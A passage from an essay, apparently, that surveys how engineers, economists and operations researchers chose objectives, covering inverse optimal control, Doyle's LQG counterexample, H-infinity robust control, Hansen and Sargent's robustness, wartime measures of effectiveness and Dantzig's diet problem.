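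Gains of 4 and 2 fail the condition. The camera arrives after 1.2 seconds, overshoots by about 16 centimeters and then settles. An engineer might prefer this for its speed, but these gains do not minimize any cost of Kalman's kind. Solving for the weights gives 16*x*² − 4*v*² + *u*², where the negative term lowers the cost when the camera moves faster.

Kreindler and Jameson (1972), in *Optimality of linear control systems*, removed this restriction by letting the cost include products of state variables and inputs, such as *xu*. They showed that every linear control law that depends only on the current state is then optimal for some quadratic cost. For example, the camera's rejected gains are optimal for the cost (*u* + 4*x* + 2*v*)², which is never negative and is zero whenever *u* = −4*x* − 2*v*. Even a terrible controller can be optimal in this sense. For the first camera, the cost (*u*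 − *x*)² is zero when the controller sets the speed equal to the distance, which sends the camera away from the mark faster and faster.

Obermayer and Muckler had already warned that a suitable loss function could make even an unstable system "optimum." After Kreindler and Jameson's theorem, an engineer who calls a linear controller optimal for some quadratic cost says nothing about it unless she also says which costs she was willing to consider. Economists have a similar problem if they let a shopper's tastes change between purchases.

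Grimble (1979), in *Optimal control of linear systems with crossproduct weighting*, recommended adding product terms to the cost because they give designers a wider range of responses to choose from. Here too, the designer starts from the desired response and works back to the cost. Park found that different costs can lead to the same control law, and Casti (1980), in *On the general inverse problem of optimal control theory*, worked out the conditions under which two costs do so.

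These results are more worrying for anyone who wants to infer a person's objective from her behavior. Obermayer and Muckler tried to do this for people who steer by hand. They took linear models that other researchers had fitted to operators tracking a target, and calculated the weights in the quadratic cost that each operator would have to be minimizing. In one set of eight models, the weight on the first state variable ranged from 64 to 5,346. The weight on the third was negative in all eight, which, taken literally, means that the operators wanted that variable to stray.

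Obermayer and Muckler didn't believe this. They suggested that the fitted models might have left out something the operators were responding to, and in one case adding a moderate response to another variable made the weights positive. The operators might also have been minimizing the absolute error instead of its square. The data came from only a few people, so the experiment is weak evidence about human steering in general, but it does show how mistakes in the model of behavior can distort the inferred objective.

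In an earlier study that they describe, Leonard compared trained operators with the best performance possible for people with their limitations, measured by mean squared error, and found that the operators usually came close. The exception was aileron control in a simulated F-80 jet, which the pilots handled loosely while concentrating on pitch. An observer who watched only the ailerons would have underestimated how much accuracy mattered to the pilots.

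### Zadeh, Rosenbrock and the defense

Before Kalman's method existed, Lotfi Zadeh, an electrical engineer later famous for fuzzy logic, objected to the search for optimal systems. The IEEE magazine Systems, Man & Cybernetics (2015) recounts his 1958 editorial "What Is Optimal?", in which he complained that engineers were beginning "to make a fetish of optimality." They would choose one performance criterion, specify which systems were acceptable and call the best of these optimal. He thought this led them to trust a system too much when it was optimal only by definition. A single criterion also leaves out everything else that matters about a system's performance. Zadeh thought a list of measures might be more suitable, though harder to handle, and he returned to the subject in a two-page note, *Optimality and non-scalar-valued performance criteria* (1963).

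The first camera illustrates both Zadeh's point and the difficulty with it. Each time the gain doubles, the total squared distance halves and the total squared speed doubles. An engineer who keeps these as two separate measures cannot call any row of the table better than another, so every positive gain is a candidate and she still has to choose. Zadeh suspected that, for decisions under uncertainty, a rule could at most identify a set of "good" designs. Cut-and-try comes close to this in practice. Each run of the program uses a scalar cost, but the engineer changes the weights only to move from one candidate to another, and she compares the results by eye on as many measures as she likes.

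However, she sees only the candidates that some choice of weights produces. If she used costs without product terms, the heavier camera with gains of 4 and 2 would never appear among them, and she could not know that she might have preferred it.

Rosenbrock and McMorran (1971), in *Good, bad, or optimal?*, attacked the method itself. Its supporters had proposed it for keeping industrial plants near a steady state, but Rosenbrock and McMorran argued that such control is usually not feasible and can have serious defects when it is. Other engineers described practical problems of both kinds, which better weights alone would not have solved. Kalman's rule needs every state variable, and Obermayer and Muckler point out that measuring them all often means measuring many high-order derivatives. A designer can estimate the missing variables, but John Doyle showed at Honeywell that the controller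 then loses its guaranteed margin of stability. Harvey and colleagues add that the optimal controller's response to high-frequency signals may fall off too slowly to meet specifications. They could make it fall faster by adding a filter, but this reduced the margin of stability.

Friedland defends the quadratic cost as a practical compromise between a real problem that nobody can solve and a somewhat artificial one that is easy to solve, and he tells designers not to feel guilty about using it. Designers often can't express their true objective mathematically, and when they can, they usually can't solve for the best controller. A quadratic cost leads to a linear rule that a computer can find. For predictions under Gaussian noise, squared error gives the same answer as many other losses, but no such result establishes how an engineer should weigh distance against effort.

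He also gives two reasons why an artificial problem can be useful. First, a machine with four state variables and two inputs has eight gains to set, but specifying how fast its motions should die out and how much they should oscillate fixes only four numbers. Infinitely many sets of gains meet that specification, and minimizing a cost is a systematic way to pick one. Second, an engineer unfamiliar with a machine may not know what response to ask for, and the method gives her a first design to work with while she learns.

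This is a good defense of using the cost to generate designs, and it depends on the engineer being able to recognize a bad design. She can usually see the harm from a badly chosen weight in the simulation and correct the weight. But the simulation uses the same matrices A and B as the calculation. If the camera's mount flexes and her model treats it as rigid, she may choose the best of a dozen simulated responses and see a different response on the rail.

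## Control theory: robust control and uncertainty about the model

An optimal controller can fail if the model used to design it is slightly wrong, even when nobody disputes its objective. Safonov and Fan (1997), in *Editorial*, the introduction to a journal issue on stability margins, describe two early design studies that drew attention to this problem. In one, an optimal controller for a Trident submarine made the vessel surface unexpectedly in simulations of moderately rough seas. In the other, the designers of a controller for the F-8C Crusader jet reported "certain theoretical weaknesses" and recommended common-sense changes to the design. Michael Athans of MIT, a leading advocate of optimal control, had consulted on the submarine study. He had already written in 1971 that the most pressing need seemed to concern inaccurate models, and from 1975 his laboratory led a shift in control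 research from optimality to robustness.

Engineers could see that something had gone wrong without rethinking their goals, because no navy wants its submarines to surface unexpectedly. Feedback exists because models are imperfect. Doyle (1996), in *Robust and optimal control*, writes that robustness "has always been the point of feedback." With a perfect model and no disturbances, an engineer could calculate every command to the camera's motor in advance and never measure the camera's position.

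Engineers express one kind of robustness as a *gain margin*, the factor by which a system's gain can change before the system becomes unstable. If the motor of the first camera, which has a gain of 2, responds a quarter of a second late, the camera still returns to its mark when the motor moves at the speed ordered. But if the motor moves more than 3.14 times as fast as ordered, each swing past the mark is larger than the last, so the gain margin is 3.14. With a gain of 4, which is optimal for a larger weight on distance, the margin is only 1.57. In a model without the delay, the camera is stable at either gain however fast the motor runs.

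### Doyle's counterexample

The linear-quadratic regulator seemed to have excellent margins. Athans's student P. K. Wong proved in 1975 that if the controller measures every state variable, the system stays stable even when the gain of each input falls by up to half or rises without limit. This guarantee does not apply to the delayed camera because its controller ignores the commands still on their way to the motor.

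Most controllers cannot measure every variable, so engineers add a *Kalman filter*, which estimates the missing ones from noisy measurements and a model. A linear-quadratic regulator combined with this filter is called a linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) controller, and it minimizes the expected quadratic cost when the noise is Gaussian. In 1978 John Doyle published a short note showing that LQG controllers have no guaranteed stability margins.

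His counterexample has two state variables:

d*x*₁/d*t* = *x*₁ + *x*₂ + *w*

d*x*₂/d*t* = *x*₂ + *u* + *w*

*y* = *x*₁ + *v*

The controller receives only *y*. The disturbance *w* has intensity σ and the measurement noise *v* has intensity 1. The cost at each moment is *q*(*x*₁ + *x*₂)² + *u*². Without control, both variables grow exponentially. The best controller sets *u* to −*f* times the sum of the two variables' estimates, where *f* = 2 + √(4 + *q*). The filter corrects each estimate by *d* times the difference between the measurement and its predicted value, where *d* = 2 + √(4 + σ).

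Now suppose that the real motor is *m* times as strong as the model assumes. The machine and its filter together have four variables, and their motions die out only if every coefficient of a certain fourth-degree polynomial is positive. One of these coefficients is

1 + (1 − *m*)*df*.

If *q* and σ are both 60, then *f* and *d* are both 10, and the coefficient is 1 + 100(1 − *m*). It is positive only if *m* is below 1.01, so a motor just over 1 percent too strong makes the optimal controller unstable. If the motor is 2 percent too strong and time is in seconds, the error eventually doubles about every 16 seconds. The other stability conditions fail if the motor is more than about 7 percent too weak. A controller that measured both variables would be stable with the same weights and any motor more than a fifth as strong as the model assumes.

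No choice of weight on the state gives the design a large margin. Larger values of *q* or σ shrink the margin further, although engineers often made such changes in the hope of improving a controller. When both are close to 0, *f* and *d* are close to 4, and the motor can still be at most 6.25 percent too strong.

The example is artificial, since the same disturbance pushes both variables equally, and it doesn't show how often real LQG designs were this fragile. But it proves that optimality guarantees no margin, so engineers must check each design, as their predecessors did. By 1996 Doyle thought that even Wong's kind of guarantee had no practical value and that the whole idea of guaranteed margins was "a bit silly." Meanwhile Harvey and colleagues, whose Honeywell project included Doyle's note, had developed a way to choose frequency-dependent LQG design parameters so that the design met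 robustness specifications. They kept the quadratic method and again worked backward from the behavior they wanted.

### Designing for the worst case

In *Feedback and Optimal Sensitivity*, Zames (1981) made uncertainty about the model part of the control problem. He described the plant (the system being controlled) as any member of a "ball" of possible plants around a nominal one. To measure how well feedback works in such cases, he used what engineers now call the *H-infinity norm*. For a stable system with one input and one output, this is the largest factor by which the system amplifies a steady oscillation, across all frequencies. It is also the largest possible ratio of output to input, with each measured by the square root of its energy.

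The H-infinity norm can rank designs differently from a quadratic cost. Suppose one design doubles vibrations in a very narrow band and removes nearly all others, while a second passes on 90 percent of every vibration. If the disturbance is white noise, which spreads its power evenly over frequencies, the first design leaves less vibration on average. But its norm is about 2, compared with 0.9 for the second, so an engineer who minimizes the norm chooses the second. This could be close to what a designer of audio equipment wants, because, as Zames points out, the disturbance there is often a narrow-band signal at an unknown frequency in the audible range.

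The norm is also useful for model errors, because of the *small-gain condition*. A signal that travels around a loop of two stable systems dies out if the product of their norms is less than 1. An engineer can apply this condition by treating the model error as a separate device connected to the rest of the loop. In Doyle's example with *f* and *d* at 10, the rest of the loop amplifies signals from this device most when they are very slow, by a factor of 100. The loop is therefore safe if the relative error is below 1 percent. This gives the same upper limit on the motor's strength as the polynomial, and an engineer who calculated the norm would have seen the danger before building anything.

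Kwakernaak (1993), in *Robust Control and H∞-Optimization*, explains that the condition is also necessary if the engineer wants stability for every error up to a given size. However, that set may contain many errors that never occur, in which case engineers call the test *conservative*. The 1 percent limit in Doyle's example applies in both directions because it covers errors that vary with frequency, whereas a motor that is simply 5 percent too weak does no harm.

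Zames preferred this norm to a quadratic one because it limits how much devices connected in series can amplify a signal. If one device amplifies signals by at most a factor of three and the next by at most a factor of two, together they amplify them by at most a factor of six. Quadratic norms give no such limit, because the first device may concentrate its output at the frequency the second amplifies most. Zames conceded that worst-case methods do not necessarily represent uncertainty more faithfully, but he was concerned "less with fidelity than with the ability to handle product systems."

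Doyle said, "We compromised on performance to get one norm that let us do everything." Most real disturbances spread over many frequencies, so he thought designing for a disturbance concentrated at the machine's worst frequency would have seemed misguided if the same norm had not also handled errors in the model. The first general solution to the resulting design problem, in 1984, required several Riccati equations of increasing size, and Keith Glover and Doyle did not find formulas almost as simple as LQG's until the late 1980s. By 1996 Fernando Paganini had partly undone the compromise by describing white noise as the set of signals that pass certain statistical tests, which let engineers include it in a worst-case analysis.

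The H-infinity norm is therefore a surrogate, much as the quadratic cost was. Its inventors said they chose it for what they could calculate with it.

### What engineers still chose by hand

Zames proved that minimizing the plain norm of a system's sensitivity to disturbances is useless, because feedback cannot bring it below 1. Physical machines stop responding to very fast commands, so feedback has no effect at high enough frequencies. The engineer has to add a weight that sets how much each frequency matters. Kwakernaak makes this weight large at low frequencies, where feedback can do most. A second weight represents how wrong the model might be at each frequency and so sets the size of the uncertainty set.

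In one of Kwakernaak's examples, a single autopilot has to steer a ship under five combinations of conditions such as speed, trim and loading. In four of the five, the ship tends to turn faster and faster if nobody steers. The designer can learn a good deal about the uncertainty from these measurements, but not how quickly the autopilot should correct the ship's course or how much it should use the rudder.

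The designer also cannot avoid that choice by asking only for robustness. If the machine is stable without a controller and no expected error would change that, the most robust controller does nothing. Kwakernaak calls such results useless and recommends designing for performance and robustness together.

In 1982 Doyle, Joseph Wall and Gunter Stein found a way to handle performance requirements and model uncertainty in one calculation, by adding what Safonov and Fan call "fictitious uncertainties." Suppose an engineer wants feedback to cut disturbances to less than a tenth of their size at every frequency. She adds an imaginary device that can amplify signals up to ten times, and requires the loop to stay stable whatever the device does. By the small-gain condition, this is equivalent to her original requirement. The calculation then treats her preference about performance as if it were uncertainty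 about the model, but she still has to choose the factor of ten.

### Economists who distrust their models

Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent brought robust control into economics. The decision maker in their *Certainty Equivalence and "Model Uncertainty"* (2004) has an *approximating model* of the economy that she considers good but not exactly right. To find a rule that works reasonably well if the model is wrong, she imagines a game against an opponent who distorts the model to hurt her. The opponent incurs a penalty of θ for each unit of squared distortion. A high θ means that she trusts her model, since the penalty then deters the opponent from large distortions.

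The same game applies to the first camera. The engineer chooses the speed *u* to minimize the integral of 4*x*² + *u*² − θ*w*², while the opponent adds a speed *w* to the camera's motion to maximize it. The solution is a gain of 2/√(1 − 1/θ) if θ is greater than 1.

| Price of distortion, θ | Opponent's push at 1 m from the mark (m/s) | Best gain | Ratio *q*/*r* with the same gain and no opponent |
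|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 4 | 0.58 | 2.31 | 5.33 |
| 2 | 1.41 | 2.83 | 8 |
| 4/3 | 3 | 4 | 16 |

Hansen and Sargent's calculation does not change the decision maker's payoff function. With quadratic payoffs and linear dynamics, she can first work out what she would do if she knew the future of everything beyond her control, just as someone who trusted the model would. She then forecasts that future using the distorted model. Her doubts therefore affect only her expectations, but they make her respond to volatility, which does not affect the best rule in the ordinary version of the problem.

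A decision maker who doubts her model must still decide how much to doubt it. Anderson, Hansen and Sargent, in *A Quartet of Semigroups for Model Specification, Robustness, Prices of Risk*, use statistical detection theory to make her guard mainly against models her data cannot easily rule out. For example, someone who has seen 100 tosses of a coin and must guess whether its chance of heads is 50 or 52 percent will be wrong about 42 percent of the time. If the alternatives are 50 and 70 percent, she will be wrong about 2 percent of the time. Someone who believes the coin is fair should therefore worry about 52 percent but hardly about 70. This is a better way to choose the size of the set of models to guard against than many engineers had, though someone must still choose an acceptable error rate.

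In *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (1986 working paper, journal article 1989), Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler derive a similar rule from axioms about preferences. They start from a thought experiment by Daniel Ellsberg, in which one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls and a second holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on the first urn, whichever color they have to bet on. No single probability explains this, because red and black in the second urn would both need a chance below 50 percent.

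Gilboa and Schmeidler's person instead has a set of probabilities and judges each bet by its lowest expected utility. If she thinks the chance of red could be anywhere from 40 to 60 percent, and her utility is proportional to money, a $100 bet on either color from the second urn is worth $40 to her, while a bet on the first urn is worth $50. She would also prefer to toss a coin to decide which color to bet on in the second urn, because she then has a 50 percent chance of winning whatever the urn contains.

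Gilboa and Schmeidler weaken the standard condition that mixing two options with the same third option never reverses a preference between them. They require it only when the third option has the same result in every state of the world. They also assume that someone who is indifferent between two options never dislikes a mixture of them. From these and some more familiar axioms, they derive one utility function and a set of probabilities, and show that their rule extends Abraham Wald's worst-case rule for statistics to personal beliefs. In *Robustness and Uncertainty Aversion*, Hansen, Sargent and colleagues (2002) then connected the two lines of work by interpreting the distorted models of robust control as Gilboa and Schmeidler's set of probabilities.

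*Objective and Subjective Rationality* also combines many probabilities with a single utility function, so the person choosing is unsure of the probabilities but knows how much she wants each outcome. Choosing one option over another is objectively rational if its expected utility is at least as high under every probability in the set, and subjectively rational if its lowest expected utility is at least as high. Neither a bet on red from Ellsberg's first urn nor one from the second is better by the objective standard, but the bet from the first urn is better by the subjective one.

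### Fear of the model and dislike of risk

A decision maker who completely trusts her model may behave exactly like one who fears it is wrong. In 1973 the control theorist David Jacobson began studying objectives that penalize the exponential of the total cost, so that very bad results count for much more than they do in an average. Peter Whittle developed this work. Hansen and Sargent show that a *risk-sensitive* objective of this kind leads to the same decision rule as their game.

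A single coin toss is enough to see why. Suppose it gives a utility of 0 or −4 with equal probability, for an average of −2. A risk-sensitive person might value it at

−2 log E[exp(−U/2)],

which is about −2.87. Another person has no special dislike of risk but imagines an opponent who can change the probabilities, at a price of 2 per unit of relative entropy, a measure of how far the new probabilities are from the old ones. The opponent does best to raise the chance of the bad result to 88 percent. Expected utility falls to −3.52, the opponent pays 0.66, and the total is again about −2.87. The two calculations always agree, whatever the possible results and their probabilities.

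An observer who sees a camera with a gain of 4 therefore can't tell why its designer chose that gain. She may have wanted a *q*/*r* of 4 but distrusted her model, with θ at 4/3. She may have trusted the model and used a risk-sensitive version of the same cost. Or she may have wanted a *q*/*r* of 16. If a test proved the model exactly right, the designer who distrusted it should lower the gain to 2, while the other two would have no reason to change anything.

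Nehring (2016) makes a related point about Gilboa and Schmeidler's theory: one cannot formally infer from behavior alone why people behave as they do. Someone who acts as if the second urn had between 40 and 60 red balls may have evidence for those limits, or may know nothing about the urn and be only moderately cautious. This makes it harder to learn people's objectives from their choices, as Russell wants to do. Different cost functions can already produce the same control law, and the observer must also separate what people want from the possibilities they are guarding against.

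### Robust pursuit of the wrong goal

For the most part, a robust controller does not protect against a badly chosen objective, even though the same rule can come from a doubt about the model or from a different objective. Suppose the engineer puts the camera's mark ten centimeters from where the photographer wants it. A robust controller will bring the camera to the wrong place whether the motor is weak or strong, or the mount is flexible. A less robust one might fail in a way that made somebody check the settings.

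Designing for robustness can make a machine respond more strongly or more weakly. Allowing for the opponent doubled the camera's gain from 2 to 4, so the camera corrects its aim more strongly. Uncertainty about fast vibrations usually has the opposite effect, because the small-gain condition then requires a weaker response at those frequencies. The direction depends on what the engineer doubts about the machine, not on whether she put the mark in the right place.

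A designer could also apply worst-case reasoning to the objective, but she would have the same problem with units as the newspaper seller who was unsure of her shortage cost. For any order, the seller's expected cost is higher if the shortage cost is $5 than if it is $1, so planning for the worst case means ordering about 83 papers. But if the two candidates are utility functions with arbitrary units, she can equally well divide the second by five. The first candidate then always gives the higher cost, and planning for the worst case means ordering 50. Hansen and Sargent's decision maker avoids this problem because she evaluates every model with the same payoff function, which makes the results comparable. This is a mathematical reason for treating uncertainty about the model differently from uncertainty about the objective, and Russell leaves it out when he complains that researchers accepted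 the first and ignored the second.

A few economists have tried to do without the common payoff function. *Economic Policy when Models Disagree* proposes a way to design policy without either a representative policymaker's utility function, which its abstract associates with the literature on ambiguity, or the reference model used in robust control.

Sometimes a designer can turn doubt about the objective into doubt about the model. A school that is unsure how well test scores reflect learning can make learning its fixed objective and treat the link between learning and scores as an unknown part of the model. Russell's robot similarly takes the human's reward as its fixed goal and treats the human's behavior as evidence about that reward. Robust methods could protect the school against a range of possible links. But somebody has to specify that range, and if higher scores mean more learning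 under every link in it, even the most cautious plan will reward teachers who drill their pupils for the test.

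## Operations research: choosing a measure of effectiveness

If a school rewards the wrong thing, a robust plan does not help until somebody notices the mistake. Scientists who advised the Allied forces in the Second World War often found mistakes of this kind. They called their work operations research, and the number they used to judge an operation its *measure of effectiveness*. Drawing on their years in the U.S. Navy's research group, Morse and Kimball (1951) wrote in *Methods of Operations Research* that in many cases the choice of this measure is the all-important decision.

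### Guns on merchant ships

Early in the war, enemy aircraft seriously damaged many British merchant ships in the Mediterranean. The British put antiaircraft guns and crews on some ships, but the program was expensive and other places needed the guns too. The crews had little training and shot down the attacking plane in only about 4 percent of attacks. People argued for nearly a year about whether the guns were worth installing, and almost decided they were not.

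When analysts finally looked at the records, they realized that the guns were there to protect the ships, so the right comparison was between ships that fired at their attackers and ships that had no gun or did not use it. Planes under fire bombed much less accurately, and the guns cut a ship's chance of being sunk by more than half. Morse and Kimball thought this more than justified the cost of the guns. If 100 attacks would have sunk 20 unarmed ships, for example, guns would have saved more than ten of them while bringing down only about four planes.

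The ships that fired may also have been faster or had more warning, since this was not a controlled experiment. Morse and Kimball caution that naive statistics can lead to serious errors when nobody controls the operations. But they also wrote that successful operations research usually improves results by a factor of 3 or 10 or more, so an analyst can start with rough figures. Here, a rough count of ships saved was more useful than an exact count of planes shot down.

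The aim of a convoy was to get ships across the ocean, so the right measure was the percentage of ships lost. An attack sank about as many ships from a large convoy as from a small one, so counting the ships sunk per attack would not show the advantage of large convoys. If an attack sinks three ships, a convoy of 30 loses 10 percent of its ships and a convoy of 60 loses 5 percent.

In another case, measuring the share of torpedoes stopped made a bad program look good. Engineers designed nets that merchant ships could hang from booms to catch torpedoes. The nets covered three-quarters of a ship and stopped 85 percent of one type of German torpedo and 20 percent of another. Given the mix of torpedoes that submarines carried, the nets should have stopped 44 percent. About 600 ships had nets by the time analysts compared the cost with the benefit. Submarines had torpedoed 25 of these ships, and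 only ten of the 25 were definitely using their nets. The nets had saved the equivalent of three or four ships with their cargoes, but installing them had cost about twice as much as those ships and cargoes were worth.

Even a better measure, such as submarines found per hour of flying, could leave something out. Officers who planned antisubmarine patrols in one region saw that their planes found most submarines close to shore. But the planes did three-quarters of their flying there, and they found about ten times as many submarines per hour in the outermost zone. When the officers moved some planes outward, submarines in the outer zone became more cautious, though planes there still found about three times as many per hour. The planes also had other uses, some of which favored staying near the coast.

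The most troubling measure in the book is the one for choosing between bombing enemy ships and bombing enemy cities. Morse and Kimball were wary of comparing the money value of the damage, since a building's price may differ greatly from its value to a nation at war. They suggested counting the months of labor the enemy would need to replace what it had lost. They wrote that destroying housing was perhaps less important than destroying factories, unless it made munitions workers less efficient. The people who lived in the houses therefore count only as labor. A commander might have accepted this as a measure of damage to war production, but whether anything else should have counted was a moral question.

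### Who should choose the measure

Morse and Kimball wanted to keep the scientist's job separate from the executive's. The scientist supplies numbers, and the executive weighs them alongside politics, morale and tradition before making the decision. But Morse and Kimball could not assign the choice of measure entirely to one or the other. Engineers could judge a traffic system by how few accidents it has, by how much traffic it carries, or by the ratio of the two, and Morse and Kimball held that the executive must help choose.

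Charles Hitch, an economist at the RAND Corporation, wrote in *Sub-Optimization in Operations Problems* (1953) that using the wrong *criterion*, his term for the rule for picking the best option, is equivalent to answering the wrong question. He complained that analysts usually adopted "the first plausible payoff function which springs to mind." If several came to mind, he wrote, they tried them all and compromised among the results.

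Hitch (1956) was blunter three years later in *Professor Koopman on Fallacies*, a response to a speech by the mathematician Bernard Koopman. He agreed with Koopman that the most common fallacies in the field came from choosing criteria badly. Hitch said results were far more sensitive to the criterion than to the mathematical model, although analysts studied and debated the model at length. He suspected that they avoided discussing criteria because it involved value judgments, which they did not consider science. He also criticized analysts who let the customer choose the criterion, arguing that no self-respecting scientist would let a customer define a problem in the scientist's own field.

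Hitch (1960) did not think objectives should be exogenous. *On the Choice of Objectives in Systems Studies* argues that analysts must help to clarify objectives and should give up false hopes that some authority will supply them. This is close to the opposite of Russell's standard model. Yet Hitch admitted that the field had no body of theory for choosing good criteria, and that most practitioners did not seem interested in developing one. These admissions support much of Russell's harsher charge, that operations research has little to offer on identifying what people want.

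Hitch did think analysts could often tell a good criterion from a very bad one. He took much of his method from economics, which he said was the only discipline he knew of that had explored the question. *Combat Problems, Weapon Systems, and the Theory of Allocation*, another 1953 paper, quotes this remark and applies standard economic analysis to choosing criteria for military operations.

### How a department can defeat the firm

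Hitch's RAND colleague Roland McKean explained why the problem is hard to avoid. A large organization cannot compare all its possible actions at once, so its leaders divide the budget and leave narrower choices to departments. In *Sub-Optimization Criteria and Operations Research*, McKean (1953) called these lower-level choices *sub-optimization*. He warned that research could make a department more efficient by its own test and still reduce the firm's profits.

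For example, suppose a sales department spends $10,000 to sell $200,000 worth of parts, and the firm earns 30 cents on each dollar of sales before selling costs. Spending another $10,000 would bring in $100,000 more in sales and add $20,000 to profits. But sales per dollar of selling cost would fall from $20 to $15, so a manager who wanted the highest ratio would refuse to spend the money. This would happen even if everyone in the department were hardworking and honest and the figures were accurate.

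McKean did not think the firm could solve this by telling everyone to maximize profits. A department usually cannot tell how a delivery schedule affects the whole firm's profits. The firm may also not have decided what it wants. One policy might bring higher profits this year and another higher profits next year, while a third does better on average in both years but carries a risk of huge losses. To rank these policies, managers must decide how much they care about risk and about the near future. Any criterion the analyst uses therefore stands in for a fuller objective that nobody has written down.

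McKean illustrated the danger of a bad surrogate with a joke about a motorcycle policeman. The policeman is about to catch a speeder when the speeder suddenly accelerates out of sight. The policeman has been judging his progress by the gap between them, so he concludes that his motorcycle has stopped, and gets off.

Hitch made a similar point with one of Koopman's examples, the screen of escorts that protects a convoy from submarines. A planner might judge a screen by the probability that it keeps submarines out. By this criterion, the best plan is to leave every ship in harbor. If the planner rules that out, the next best plan is probably to pack the escorts very densely, but that would leave fewer screens, and perhaps not enough ships would get across. The planner could add another constraint to prevent this. Hitch concluded that a low-level criterion must be consistent with the higher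 aim, in this case moving ships, and that analysts should beware of criteria that need repeated constraints to avoid absurd results.

He concluded that analysts need only understand the larger problem well enough to choose a smaller one whose solution will help, rather than solve every problem at the highest level. Hitch and McKean's 1960 book, *The Economics of Defense in the Nuclear Age*, brought such ideas to a much wider audience. According to Acquisition Talk's *The issue of centralized control in defense budgeting* (2019), the book launched Robert McNamara's reforms of the Pentagon budget. In a study written with McKean in 1963 and 1964, James Schlesinger argued for central control of expensive decisions that affect one another, such as the structure of the armed forces. He thought the Pentagon could safely leave cheap, independent research projects to lower levels, because choices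 made there need not damage the overall objectives.

### The cheapest adequate diet

The mathematician George Dantzig, who had worked on planning for the Air Force, recalled that military planners at first had no explicit objective. They followed many ground rules set by their superiors, because nobody had a practical way to calculate the best plan. In 1947 Dantzig devised the *simplex method*, which finds the highest or lowest value of a weighted sum when the limits on the choices are also expressed as weighted sums. Problems of this form are called linear programs. Once planners could solve them, writing down an objective became worthwhile.

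Dantzig's colleagues tested the method on a problem from the economist George Stigler, who three decades later would defend stable tastes with Gary Becker. In 1945 Stigler had asked how cheaply a person could buy an adequate diet. He had prices for 77 foods and a list of nine nutritional requirements. If *x*₁ to *x*₇₇ are the amounts of each food and *p*₁ to *p*₇₇ their prices, the problem is to minimize

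*p*₁*x*₁ + … + *p*₇₇*x*₇₇,

where no amount is negative and, for each of the nine requirements,

*a*₁*x*₁ + … + *a*₇₇*x*₇₇ ≥ *b*.

Here *b* is the amount of the nutrient a person needs, and each *a* is how much of it one unit of that food contains.

In an example with two foods, beans cost 3 cents a serving and provide 4 units of energy and 1 of vitamins. Cabbage costs 2 cents a serving and provides 1 unit of energy and 2 of vitamins. A man who needs at least 18 units of energy and 8 of vitamins spends the least by eating four servings of beans and two of cabbage, for 16 cents. If he refuses to eat more than three servings of beans, he needs six of cabbage and pays 21 cents.

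Stigler had no direct method for solving the full problem. By eliminating foods and experimenting, he found a diet that, according to *History of the Diet Problem*, cost $39.93 a year at 1939 prices. It included 285 pounds of dried navy beans, or more than three-quarters of a pound a day. The diet was monotonous because with nine requirements there is always a cheapest diet that uses no more than nine foods. In the fall of 1947, nine clerks with desk calculators applied the simplex method to Stigler's data. According to Dantzig's account, quoted in Conversable Economist's *When George Dantzig Optimized His Personal Diet Problem* (2025), the work took about 120 man-days and produced an optimum of $39.69, 24 cents less than the cost of Stigler's diet.

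Stigler recognized that his objective differed from what people want from food. He wrote that "no one recommends these diets for anyone, let alone everyone." Low-cost diets by professional dietitians cost two or three times as much, because they allowed for taste, variety, prestige and custom. Stigler wanted to separate the cost of these things from the cost of nourishment, and by his figures they added very roughly $40 to $80 a year. The nutritional requirements for which the clerks found the exact optimum were also provisional. Stigler said experts had set them "perhaps prematurely and certainly very tentatively," and Bassi (1976) reports that nutritionists had by then identified almost twice as many basic requirements.

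### Dantzig's dinner

In the early 1950s Dantzig moved to RAND, and his doctor told him to lose weight, so he decided to let a computer choose his meals. He limited the diet to 1,500 calories a day, gathered data on more than 500 foods and changed the objective from saving money to feeling full. As a surrogate for fullness, he used the weight of each food minus the weight of the water in it.

Dantzig's colleague Ray Fulkerson thought he was crazy. "We solve models to obtain optimal schedules of activities for others to follow," Fulkerson said. Dantzig went ahead anyway, and each day he told his wife Anne the computer's results. The rest of the first menu was odd but conceivable, and all but one item on the second looked plausible.

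| Day | The computer's suggestion | What was wrong | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 gallons of vinegar | The data gave vinegar a water content of zero | Dantzig decided vinegar was not a food |
| 2 | 200 bouillon cubes a day | Nothing in the model limited salt | At most three cubes a day |
| 3 | 2 pounds of bran a day | Bran scores well on dry weight, but Anne thought this much would put him in the hospital | A limit on bran |
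| 4 | 2 pounds of blackstrap molasses | Its nutrients were much like those of bran | Anne took over the menu |

The vinegar came from a mistake in the data, since vinegar is mostly water and would have scored close to zero with the right figure. A missing constraint on salt explains the bouillon. Dantzig tried four cubes in a cup of hot water, had to spit it out, and asked his doctor why the nutritional requirements didn't limit salt. The doctor replied that most people had enough sense not to eat too much. Dantzig said that upper bounds on variables in linear programming began this way.

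The bran is harder to explain as an oversight. If dry weight made people feel full, eating plenty of bran would be a sensible way to feel full. Dantzig limited the bran but kept the same objective, so the computer chose molasses next. This was the problem Hitch warned about, in which each new constraint rules out one absurd answer and allows another. Dantzig might have done better to ask people how full they felt after various meals and change the objective accordingly.

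Anne Dantzig told her husband that the menus contained some good ideas and put him on a diet of her own, and he lost 22 pounds. She treated the computer's answers as candidates, much as control engineers treated the controllers they got from a quadratic cost. Her husband published the story in 1990, nearly forty years later, and had probably polished it.

### Critics inside the field

Hitch wrote in 1956 that the field's journals contained mostly articles on mathematical techniques, such as linear programming, and case studies whose criteria had plainly been chosen without much thought. Two founders of the field, C. West Churchman and Russell Ackoff, who wrote one of its first textbooks with Leonard Arnoff in 1957, later made a broader version of this complaint. In 1967 Churchman wrote about "wicked problems," which people cannot even agree how to formulate. He argued that an analyst who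 solves a manageable piece of such a problem and lets the client believe it is the whole is deceiving the client.

Ackoff went further in "The Future of Operational Research Is Past" (1979). He charged that analysts had come to fit problems to their techniques rather than the reverse. He said managers face sets of interacting problems, which he called messes, and the optimal solution to a model of one part may be a poor solution to the whole mess. Most of this criticism does not apply to the wartime cases. Morse and Kimball reported that the studies with the most striking effects usually needed only simple analysis, because the difficulty was in finding the right way to look at the problem. Success with harder mathematics later made it tempting to start from the method.

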